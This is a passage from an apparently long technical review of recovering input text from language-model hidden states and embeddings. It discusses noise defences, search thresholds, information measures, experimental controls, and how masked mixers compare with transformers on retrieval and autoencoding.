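Bell trained a network with 57 million parameters to turn GPT-2's sixth-layer states, one for each position, back into text. It trained separately for each kind of noise, and the test used 500 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens:

| Noise | Exact matches (%) | Token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Even, strength 5 | 22.6 | 95.3 |
| Diagonal, strength 5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

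The evenly spread noise had a standard deviation of 5 in every coordinate. The fall in exact matches makes the noise look more damaging than it was, because independent errors at this token accuracy would leave only 21 percent of the passages exact. The median gap between the right token and its nearest rival in this layer was about 47, more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise. At that gap, the chance of confusing the two is about one in a million, so a left-to-right search through the candidates would probably make fewer mistakes than the trained network did.

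Diagonal noise is weaker in coordinates that have more effect on the model's predictions. The zero exact matches are less impressive than they look, because "strength 5" doesn't mean the same amount of noise in the two designs. Bell's formula gives the KL divergence caused by diagonal noise as $d\sigma^2/2$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which is 9,600 nats for GPT-2 at strength 5. Replacing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would cause a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. The formula holds only for small noise, so it doesn't give the true divergence here, but noise on this scale must overwhelm the state. The inverter got 1.1 percent of tokens right, which is probably fewer than if it had always answered "the".

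### Can noise hide the text and leave the model useful?

Bell tested the effect of noise with 1,536 combinations of noise design, strength and layer across five models. All the noise was Gaussian, meaning it followed a bell curve in every direction, though the curve could be wider in some directions than others.

Bell measured usefulness as the share of texts for which the noise left the model's top next-token prediction unchanged. To measure privacy, Bell gave an attacker the noisy last-token state and a bank of 50,000 candidate texts, and recorded how often the attacker picked the right one. Usefulness counted as moderate if at least half the predictions stayed the same, and privacy counted as moderate if the attacker succeeded at most half the time. None of the 1,536 combinations achieved both, even when Bell lowered the standard for usefulness to 20 percent. At 10 percent, only three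 qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2.

One noise design for Mistral-7B hid most texts, but only from an attacker who didn't know the design. It put all the noise into 128 of the state's 4,096 directions, chosen to cause as much confusion as possible relative to the damage to the predictions. An attacker who picked the nearest candidate in a bank of 500 succeeded 7 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 percent for other designs that damaged the predictions equally. An attacker who knew the design ignored the 128 noisy directions and identified every text from the remaining 3,968.

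Small differences in many directions add up. Suppose two states differ in each of 4,096 coordinates by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. No single coordinate does much to distinguish them, but the total distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$ standard deviations. By the formula above, an attacker would confuse the two only 0.07 percent of the time. Noise has to blur nearly every direction to hide the text, and the model's predictions deteriorate before it does. The designs that left the simple attacker at 93 to 95 percent had already raised the KL divergence to about 7 nats, which made the tokens the model should have predicted about a thousand times less likely on average.

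The attacker's task was much easier than reconstruction, since the right text was always in the bank. When Bell trained a decoder to write out the text from a clean last-token state in GPT-2, the decoder got 7.8 percent of the tokens right and never reproduced a complete passage. Bell also trained a transformer from scratch that computes its predictions from a narrow part of each state. This model combined moderate usefulness with moderate privacy, so not all transformers lack that middle ground, but it was considerably worse at predicting text.

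### How evenly is the information spread?

Bell also measured how much of the gap between candidate tokens remains when only some directions are kept. For $k$ random directions out of $d$, the expected share is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In GPT-2, 128 random directions kept 40.8 percent of the gap, as expected. We learn little about GPT-2 from this match, because random directions keep that share of almost any difference, however it is spread across the dimensions.

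The 128 directions that affect GPT-2's predictions most are a better test. They kept 39.4 percent, so they were no better than random directions at separating tokens. The other 640 kept 92 percent. The spread isn't perfectly even, though. Bell's figures for ten models imply that the most important direction accounts for about 3 to 7 percent of the squared differences between texts, compared with 0.13 percent or less if the spread were even.

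### The 2,202nd neuron

In *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, Badger reports that recovery from Llama 7B fails abruptly when too much of each state is dropped. If the information is spread this widely, the loss should be gradual. He ran his joint search for "Mario the man versus Mario the idea" but matched only the first part of the state at each position. The search recovered every token with 2,202 of the 4,096 neurons (the numbers that make up a state) and none with 2,201. When he used only the attention steps, without the feed-forward parts, the search needed 2,083 neurons.

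Badger compares this with a noisy communication channel. In Claude Shannon's theory, each channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which suitable coding can get messages through with almost no errors. On this reading, a layer with 2,202 neurons is just wide enough to carry the sentence. This would also explain why Badger got better reconstructions from larger models, whose layers are wider.

The numbers are inconsistent with a capacity limit. At 16-bit precision, 2,201 neurons hold 35,216 bits, while identifying one of Llama's 32,000 tokens at each position takes 15. Removing one neuron reduces the capacity by less than 0.05 percent. If neurons behave roughly like random directions, the gap between candidate tokens is about 73 percent of its full size with either 2,201 or 2,202 neurons. Apart from rounding, the calculation has no random noise.

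A threshold in the search is a better explanation. With 2,201 neurons, the search has 2,201 equations for 4,096 unknowns at each position, so its random start affects much of the result. All positions also share one learning rate and one total error, so a search that stalls or becomes unstable can fail to recover any token. Gradient searches can be nearly all-or-nothing even with complete states. Słowikowski and Majewski tracked the correct token's rank in the candidate list. The median rank reached the top before step 300 for tokens that their search got right, but never did for the others, even after 2,000 steps.

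Badger checked whether the threshold depended on which neurons he kept. In the attention-only version, he recovered every token using neurons 1,000 to 3,083, but none using neurons 1,000 to 2,083. So a different set of about 2,083 neurons also works. But the failed set had only about 1,083 neurons, so the test doesn't show that the threshold is the same for both sets. It also doesn't show whether the threshold comes from the neurons' capacity or from the search, since either could depend on the number of neurons. He reports the threshold for only one sentence, without repeated random starts.

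If SipIt still recovered the sentence from the first 2,201 neurons, the threshold would be a limit of Badger's search rather than of the information in those neurons. SipIt would probably succeed with far fewer, since two or three 16-bit numbers per position can take enough distinct values to tell 32,000 tokens apart.

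## What does a successful or failed reconstruction prove?

The 2,202-neuron threshold is more likely a property of the search than of the layer. To tell which it is, a researcher needs to know, besides the token accuracy, how closely the search matched the recorded states and whether the returned text reproduces those states when run through the model.

### When the search succeeds

If a search returns the original text, and the model turns that text into the recorded states again, the states were enough to determine the input, given the other information the search had. That information usually includes the model's weights, its vocabulary and the length of the text. Giving the search more information reduces how much the states must supply. They must supply about 15.6 bits per token with the full GPT-2 vocabulary, but only 2.3 with Badger's five-word vocabulary.

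One success doesn't rule out a second text with the same states, because the search may have found the right text by chance. Many successes make it implausible that texts often share the same states. The brute-force search by Nikolaou and colleagues tried tokens in random order and stopped at the first match. If a wrong token also passed the test at one position in a hundred, the search would have tried the wrong token first in about half of those cases and made at least ten or so mistakes in 2,000 tokens, but it made none. Rare failures are harder to exclude. A perfect score on 100 texts is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent on similar texts.

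### When the search fails

The true input reproduces the target hidden states, so its loss is near zero. If a search ends with a loss well above zero, a better input exists, and the wrong tokens show only that the search didn't find it.

A reconstruction can fail because of how the optimizer is set up. In tests by Słowikowski and Majewski, plain Adam often produced an early spike in the loss that threw the search off course. Gradually lowering the learning rate and capping the gradients removed the spike and raised the share of exact matches, even though the hidden states were the same.

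Noisy hidden states need a different test of success, because even the original text no longer matches them exactly. Onoo and colleagues, who added noise on purpose, could have compared the final loss of each search with the loss of the original text. They counted a text as recovered if fewer than 30 percent of its tokens were wrong, which is much looser than requiring every token to be correct.

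A search can also match the states closely and still return the wrong tokens, which means that embeddings far from the true ones give nearly the same states. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* demonstrates this with an experiment that starts from the correct embeddings. Badger took the embeddings of "The sky is blue.", randomly shifted some of their coordinates, and used gradient descent on the other coordinates to restore the original output. As he repeated this on trained GPT-2, the text drifted to "elsius sky is blue." and eventually to "elsius skyelsiuselsius."

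With twelve blocks, the embeddings moved ten times as far as the output, and up to about 100 times as far when he took more gradient steps after each shift. In a related experiment on GPT-2, he moved the embeddings in a direction that should have left the output almost unchanged, and the output moved more than 20 times as far as the embeddings. Together, these figures suggest that GPT-2 responds at least 200 times as strongly to some changes in its input as to others.

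Informal experiments posted on a forum in 2025 produced a similar effect with the predictions of ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in missing words. For "The animal that says bark is a ____", it predicts "dog". The experimenter adjusted the embeddings until the predictions matched those for the same sentence with "neigh", where the answer is "horse". The search converged quickly, but after 500 steps the vector for "bark" had moved by only 0.8, while the embedding of "neigh" was about 2.5 away. Even after 10,000 steps, the nearest token was still "bark", so converting the vector back to a token would return the word that makes the model predict "dog".

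The experimenter then tried Llama-3.2-1B, starting from 64 sequences of random vectors. In under 1,000 steps, the average KL divergence from the target predictions fell below 0.01, though nearly every coordinate had moved by less than 0.02. The nearest tokens changed this time, but they were nonsense. The experimenter concluded that an input that reproduces the target predictions almost perfectly lies close to almost any starting point.

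That conclusion is plausible for predictions at a single position. Such a search has many more numbers to adjust than to match for all but the shortest texts, and unlikely tokens barely affect the KL divergence. The full set of hidden states is a much stricter target, so the forum experiments can't show how many near-matches it allows. Badger's drifting sentence is better evidence of this.

Neither experiment found two texts with indistinguishable hidden states. To look for such a pair, the researcher has to convert the vectors to tokens and run them through the model. If the new states differ from the recorded ones, the model distinguishes the texts, and the error came from the search or the conversion. If a wrong text reproduces the recorded states to within the tolerance, the states lack the information needed to tell the two texts apart at that tolerance. No published search seems to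 have found such a text in a language model at full precision.

Badger ran a weaker version of this check on several reconstructions by comparing the most likely next token. But very many texts share the same most likely next token, so a match is poor evidence that the hidden states match.

### Why mutual information can't grade the layers

Since so much depends on the search, a measure that doesn't need one would be useful. The standard candidate is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the states reduces the uncertainty about the text:

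$$I(X;R) = H(X) - H(X \mid R)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $R$ is the recorded states, and $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome. If no two texts produce the same states, the states determine the text. The second term is then zero, and the mutual information equals $H(X)$ at every layer, whatever the weights.

In the toy model with three tokens, the nine equally likely two-token texts have an entropy of 3.17 bits. When $w = 1$, collisions in the last-token state reduce the mutual information between text and state to 2.20 bits. When $w = 1.001$, the mutual information is 3.17 bits again, although the states of ab and ba are only 0.001 apart, at 3.002 and 3.001. Mutual information therefore detects collisions but doesn't measure how hard two texts are to tell apart.

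*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) made this point years before the proof for transformers. It showed that in networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs, and for discrete inputs it is constant for all but a negligible set of weights. Earlier researchers had reported that networks compress their inputs during training, but they had calculated the mutual information after sorting each neuron's output into bins.

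The bin width largely determines the result. For one network with 4,096 inputs, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the estimate approached its maximum of 12 bits with small bins. With larger bins, it fell during training because the states of similar inputs moved closer together. Bin width also changes the estimate in the toy model at $w = 1.001$, where rounding the state to whole numbers gives 2.20 bits and rounding it to thousandths gives 3.17. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls such estimation in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile".

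Adding random noise to the states lets the measure take intermediate values, because the noise makes nearby states harder to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues developed a reliable estimator for this case, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer, so it can't be used for a layer with 768 numbers, let alone 4,096.

### Usable information

An encrypted message determines its contents, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define information relative to what a reader is able to do. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Usable information is then

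$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid R)$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[R](X)\bigr]$$

$f[R](X)$ is the probability that method $f$ assigns to the true text given the states. Its negative logarithm is a penalty in bits, which is zero when that probability is 1. The symbol $\inf$ denotes the lowest average penalty that methods in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, and $\varnothing$ means that the method gets no states. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

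Suppose a hidden state comes from one of four equally likely tokens. Without the state, the best prediction gives each token a probability of 1/4, for a penalty of 2 bits. Now suppose a gradient search returns the right token 70 percent of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other three. The best use of its answer is to give the returned token a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The average penalty is

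$$-0.7 \log_2 0.7 - 0.3 \log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

so the usable information is 0.64 bits. A reader who can test all four tokens with a forward pass gets the full 2 bits from the same state.

Reconstruction accuracy is a rough measure of this kind for a reader who has the model's weights, a particular optimizer and a fixed number of steps. If all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens were equally likely, an accuracy of 80 percent would correspond to about 11.8 of the 15.6 bits per token. The measure is a lower limit for a reader who can choose from more methods, because the formula uses the best method in the set and an experiment usually tries only a few.

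Unlike the formula, accuracy also doesn't subtract what the reader could have guessed without the states. This matters little for a gradient search with no knowledge of English, but a lot for a trained decoder. Badger's entropy ratio has a similar weakness, because a decoder that has learned only which tokens are common scores above zero.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful. This could explain why one search on Llama got a higher F1 score at layer 24 than at layer 16. The later layer may hold the same information in a form that the search handles better.

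The amount of usable information in a layer depends on the reader. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if the reader may use any function, two representations are equally useful whenever each determines the other. For real texts, the layers of an injective model do determine each other. A reader with SipIt recovers the full text from every layer of GPT-2, at least on the texts tested so far. To get a graded result, a researcher has to weaken the reader or damage the states, and then report which reader was used along with the score.

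The distance per differing token that von Strauss measured is a matter of degree and can be calculated without a reader. Its smallest values in a large sample roughly indicate how much noise would make two texts indistinguishable, but they don't show how hard it is to recover a text from its hidden state.

### Controls

A failed search is evidence about a layer only if the same search succeeds in a comparable case where the input is known to be recoverable. Badger's small network without attention was a sensible first test, but GPT-2 is now a better one because SipIt has recovered texts from it. If a new search fails on those texts, the failure is due to the search. A network that must lose information, such as the narrow ones Badger built for images, is useful as the opposite test because no search can recover every input from it.

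Badger also ran many of his searches on networks with random weights. This control helps separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, but the scale of those random weights also affects the results.

To test with a mismatched target, the researcher runs the search on the hidden states of one text and scores the result against another. Any tokens that still match are due to chance or to knowledge of the language. Zhao and colleagues similarly trained their decoder on states paired with unrelated texts. Onoo and colleagues compared their error rates on 64 texts with the rates expected by chance. A gradient search over the whole GPT-2 vocabulary would match almost no tokens by chance, but a search limited to five words would match one position in five on average.

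The forward-pass check is the most widely used of these controls and takes the least work to add to an old result. Nikolaou and colleagues, Słowikowski and Majewski, Skapars and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues all built one into their searches.

Reconstructing the same text from several random starts would show how much the result depends on the starting point. Badger published several reconstructions for some untrained GPT-2 blocks, but usually only one for each trained model and setting. Skapars and colleagues restarted their search from random values as part of the method rather than as a control. Słowikowski and Majewski averaged over many texts but fixed the random seed, so their results don't measure the variation between starts.

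They did report the remaining loss in unusual detail, recording at each position one loss for the vector the search found and another for the token they chose. A low first loss with a high second one means the vector matched the state but the token didn't, which is hard to tell from accuracy alone. Badger had a threshold for the remaining loss from the start, but he doesn't report for every search whether the loss reached it. No study seems to have used all six controls.

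### Two readings of a failed search

In the masked-mixer paper, Badger concludes from poor reconstructions that transformers lose most of the input. The idea goes back to his work on images, where he argued that reconstructions become less accurate in deeper layers because more inputs fit the same output. This inference is reasonable for images because any grid of pixel values is an image. If a reconstruction has the wrong spots but produces nearly the same output as the original, it is a second valid input that the layer barely distinguishes from the first.

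The inference is much weaker for text. Badger writes that accurate reconstruction is equivalent to invertibility "only within the feasible input domain", and his search leaves that domain because the vectors it finds usually aren't the embeddings of any text. Accurate reconstructions are therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes between the tested texts, but inaccurate ones aren't evidence that it fails to.

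His conclusion is better supported as a claim about usable information. With 500 steps of plain gradient descent, he could recover much less from the last layer of his small transformers than from the last layer of his mixers. That measurement is still valid, but the differences in width and starting weights limit what it shows about attention.

Nikolaou and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that if an inversion method or a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". (A probe is a small model trained to read some property of the text from a hidden state.) Their theorem supports this for exact hidden states of the models it covers, but not for rounded or noisy states. No method could recover the texts that collided in von Strauss's 4-bit test from the rounded states alone.

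Even for exact states, "missing" information can mean information that the state doesn't determine or information that a simple method can't extract from it. A state that determines the whole sentence also determines whether its subject is plural, so in Shannon's sense that information is present at every layer. If a simple probe can read it from layer 6 but not from layer 2, the layers in between have made it usable for a simple probe. Later layers are also limited in what they can extract. SipIt may recover a token by running dozens or hundreds of candidates through the network, but the next layer receives the hidden states once and can do only a fixed amount of computation on them.

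## Does recoverability predict what a model does well?

If later layers can use only what they can extract in a single pass, the ease of recovering an input might predict which tasks a model learns well. Badger proposed this in the masked-mixer paper. He expected models with easily recovered inputs to learn faster on tasks that need the whole input, such as reproducing a text or picking it out from thousands of others. He expected no advantage on tasks where many inputs share one answer, such as next-token prediction, since "the" can follow many texts.

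To test the hypothesis, Badger trained masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed learned weights, and Llama-style transformers on the same data. Most runs took 200,000 steps, or about 20 hours on four V100 chips. The models usually had 16 layers, with a width of 1,024 for mixers and 512 for transformers.

### Predicting one token or many

On 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu, mixers trained more efficiently with windows shorter than 512 tokens, and transformers did better with longer ones. At 512 tokens, the mixer's loss was 2.0 percent higher than the transformer's.

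Badger's explanation is that mapping 128 tokens to a single token is closer to one-to-one than mapping 1,024 tokens to a single token. But neither map is close to one-to-one. With his vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, even the shorter window allows about $10^{500}$ texts, and there are only 8,000 possible outputs.

The ranking also depends on the hardware. On TinyStories, a well-tuned transformer reached a loss of 1.71 on an RTX 3060, and the best mixer reached 1.82. On four V100s, which can't run a faster implementation of attention, the transformer reached 1.73 and a mixer 1.72. The choice of transformer matters too. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, did worse than the mixer on both TinyStories and FineWeb-edu.

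Comparing mixers with each other avoids some of these problems. Flat mixers, which pass more information between positions than the original design with two mixing steps, also learned TinyStories faster. At width 512, their loss was 1.89, compared with 2.08 for the original design, but the gap narrowed at width 1,024, where the losses were 1.86 and 1.89. Badger calls the correlation rough and says it is less clear among Llama models.

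He then had the models predict two tokens instead of one, which narrowed the gap at 512 tokens from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. The change is in the predicted direction but too small to mean much without repeated runs.

Mixers and transformers did almost equally well when they had to predict the last 256 tokens of a text from the first 256 in a single pass. This task doesn't necessarily need the whole input, even though it has as many outputs as inputs. Most of the later tokens are nearly impossible to guess that far ahead, so both models may have learned little more than the topic and the common words.

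### Storing a text in one vector

An autoencoder must reproduce its input, so it needs every token. Badger's autoencoder compressed 512 tokens into the last token's hidden state and gave the decoder that vector at every position. After training on FineMath, a collection of about 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the mixers performed far better than the transformers.

The transformer decoder probably could not have succeeded in this test. A standard Llama decoder given identical vectors would have to make the same prediction at every position despite its position encoding, for the same reason that "a" and "aaa" can share a last-token state. A mixer avoids this because it has separate learned weights for each position.

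In a follow-up, *Language Mixers IV*, Badger wrote that the repeated vector was probably a problem, although he thought the position encoding would still make the positions differ. He gave each position a different section of the vector instead, and mixers still outperformed transformers. In his 2026 work on memory models, Badger reports that mixer autoencoders recovered 91.8 percent of the tokens and transformer autoencoders recovered 43.3 percent. For 256-token texts, the figures were 99.6 and 95.4 percent.

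The mixer's vector was twice as large, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a later experiment by Badger, a mixer with a 512-number vector reached an entropy ratio of 0.95, while the transformer with a vector of that size had reached 0.70. This is good evidence that mixers learn to compress text more easily than transformers do, but weaker evidence that recoverability predicts performance on other tasks, because autoencoding itself tests recoverability.

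### Finding the right text among thousands

Retrieval is a more useful test because the model never has to reproduce the text. Badger used Llama-3-8B to write a one-sentence summary of each FineMath passage. Given a summary, a model had to find the matching passage in a set of candidates by comparing the angle between the summary's vector and each candidate's vector.

The mixer and the transformer first learned next-token prediction, using about 80 V100-hours each. They then trained on 380,000 pairs of summaries and passages to give matching texts vectors that point in similar directions. Badger also tested e5 Mistral Instruct, a retrieval model with 7 billion parameters. He estimates that its initial training took about 10,000 times as much computing.

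| Model | Correct among 32 (%) | Among 1,024 (%) | Among 8,192 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked mixer | 98.2 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| Mixer autoencoder | 97.1 | 82.1 | 64.5 |
| e5 Mistral Instruct | 95.1 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 72.6 | 50.4 |
| Transformer autoencoder | 94.4 | 73.1 | 53.3 |

The comparison with e5 Mistral is biased toward the mixer. The mixer had been trained on summaries from the same generator, and its initial training data included the passages it later had to find, though not their summaries. On an earlier set made from FineWeb-edu, e5 Mistral scored around 100 percent among 32 candidates and the mixer scored 92.8 percent. Badger then built the FineMath set because the earlier one was too easy for e5 Mistral.

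The small transformer is a fairer comparison because it had the same training data as the mixer. With 180,000 training pairs and both models at width 512, the mixer found the right passage among 32 candidates 81.2 percent of the time and the transformer 66.2 percent, so width doesn't explain the difference. The transformer scored lower even though it had used about twice as much compute in its initial training.

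Roughly doubling the number of pairs then raised the transformer's score from 66.2 to 95.0 percent, which suggests that much of its earlier weakness came from too little retrieval training. Doubling the pairs again helped much less. From these dataset sizes, Badger extrapolates that the transformer would need more than $10^{39}$ times as much retrieval data to match the mixer among 8,192 candidates. Three points can't support that estimate, particularly since he used the same learning rate for both architectures in retrieval training, even though he had found that they needed different ones for next-token prediction.

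He also tried leaving the language models unchanged and training a separate network to match their vectors. With 512 candidates, the loss was 0.88 for the mixer's vectors and 1.84 for the transformer's. With 1,024 candidates, the transformer's loss rose to 6.93, the same as uniform guessing. The matching network had learned nothing in that case, so the result is not evidence of how much information the vectors held.

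### How much of a text does retrieval need?

Badger's prediction for retrieval assumes the task needs most of the input, and his results give reason to doubt this. Untrained mixers allow almost perfect reconstruction from their full set of states, but retrieval training failed when he started from them. He concedes there is "no simple relationship" between reconstruction accuracy and performance.

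The autoencoders are a more direct test, because they learned to keep the whole text in the vector used for retrieval. The mixer autoencoder still did worse at retrieval than the mixer trained on next-token prediction, though its encoder had only half as many layers. Training it longer much improved its reconstructions but raised its retrieval score among 8,192 candidates only from 64.5 to 65.0 percent.

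Retrieval training seems to remove most of the recoverable text. Badger trained a mixer autoencoder for retrieval and then trained a new decoder on its vectors. The decoder recovered 5.46 percent of the tokens, about the same as from a mixer that had never been trained as an autoencoder. For a transformer trained for retrieval, the figure was 5.29 percent.

This makes sense, because singling out one of 8,192 passages takes only 13 bits, while a 512-token passage contains about 1,000 bits at the small transformer's loss on FineMath. A summary describes a passage's main point, so a vector that captures that point may be enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) reaches the compatible theoretical result that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible vectors grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Queries about arbitrary details would require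 the vector to retain more of the text, but Badger's summaries don't test such queries.

Independent research on text embeddings also shows that retrieval performance and recoverability can vary separately. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, a trained method that recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly, each from a single vector. It worked on transformers that were among the best embedding models of the time, so a model with attention can be both good at retrieval and easy to invert. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) found that rounding the vectors made Vec2Text less effective but preserved retrieval performance.

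### Looking up earlier words

A simpler explanation for why transformers do better than masked mixers at next-token prediction in long texts is that attention weights depend on the text. Suppose "Ada Quill" appears once and "Ada" appears again 400 tokens later. Attention can compare the new "Ada" with every earlier position, find the match and make "Quill" more likely. A masked mixer's weights are the same for every text, so it can't give a position more weight because "Ada" appeared there.

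Researchers call this ability associative recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that standard attention has its clearest advantage over more efficient linear versions when the preceding token is an exact cue to a distant mention. According to earlier research cited in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), associative recall accounts for most of the difference between attention and gated convolutions, which also lack attention's way of matching tokens.

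If this explanation is right, transformers should do better relative to mixers as the window grows, because longer texts contain more distant repetitions. It may also explain why the mixer's disadvantage was larger on mathematical text, which keeps reusing symbols and numbers. The losses Badger published in 2026 give a gap of 6.6 percent on FineMath and 2.1 percent on FineWeb-edu. He could test the explanation by checking whether the mixer's extra loss falls mainly on rare word pairs that appeared earlier in the text.

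*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could read up to 30 pairs of keys and values and return the value for one key. A standard transformer always succeeded. A model that mixes positions with fixed random weights succeeded 11 percent of the time, while picking one of the listed values at random would succeed about 13 percent of the time. A third model, which computed attention from the text using random, untrained matrices, succeeded 97 percent of the time. The models therefore did well when their attention weights depended on the text, even if they hadn't learned how to compute those weights.

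Masked mixers learn their weights, so they should do better than the random version. But *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models* found a similar weakness in mixers whose learned weights depend only on the distance between positions. On a test of extracting facts from web pages, these mixers scored 3.7 percent and a transformer scored 21.1 percent. Their scores were close on general language tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best ending for a passage.

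A model may need text-dependent weights in only some of its attention heads. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced a quarter of the heads with fixed patterns, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by less than 1 percent. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* likewise traces poor retrieval from context to a small subset of heads. In *Deconstructing Attention* (2025), perplexity doubled when every layer computed attention without using its current states, but predictive performance changed little when such layers were combined with standard ones.

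### Easy to use for what?

Transformers almost surely give every text its own state, so Badger's hypothesis has to be about how easily the information in that state can be used, which depends on the task. Retrieval measures the angle between two vectors, while a model that copies a text can use the states at every earlier position. Neither process resembles 500 steps of gradient descent, so an input that is easy to recover by gradient descent needn't be easy to use for either task.

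In the Toeplitz mixer experiments, transformers didn't have to pack the text into one vector before copying it, and they learned to copy 512 tokens about as efficiently as the mixers did. The hypothesis would seem to predict that transformers are bad at copying, because copying needs every token.

Badger found a similar mismatch when he compared Mamba with a mixer that has a fixed-size memory. At width 512, the mixer was much better at storing a text in one vector, with an entropy ratio of 0.86 against Mamba's 0.63. But after 10,000 steps of training on copying, Mamba copied 97 percent of the tokens correctly and the mixer 69 percent, though Mamba needed more compute at that width. In the same paper, Badger describes retention as "of relatively minor importance" for next-token prediction in transformers and masked mixers, because they have access to every earlier token. That limits his original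 hypothesis mainly to models that have to compress their input.

Badger's experiments with such compressed memories come closest to separating whether information is present from whether a model uses it. He trained an encoder to preserve 256-token chunks in single vectors, froze it, and gave the vectors to a transformer decoder. A decoder trained only on next-token prediction got 42.6 percent of tokens right on repeated text, barely more than the 42.3 percent it got on ordinary text. Adding copying to its training raised accuracy on repeated text to 82.7 percent. It also raised the code completion score on one benchmark from 13.2 to 16.5, while scores on general language tests changed little. The frozen encoder had preserved the text in both cases, but the decoder made much use of it only after training on a task that required it.
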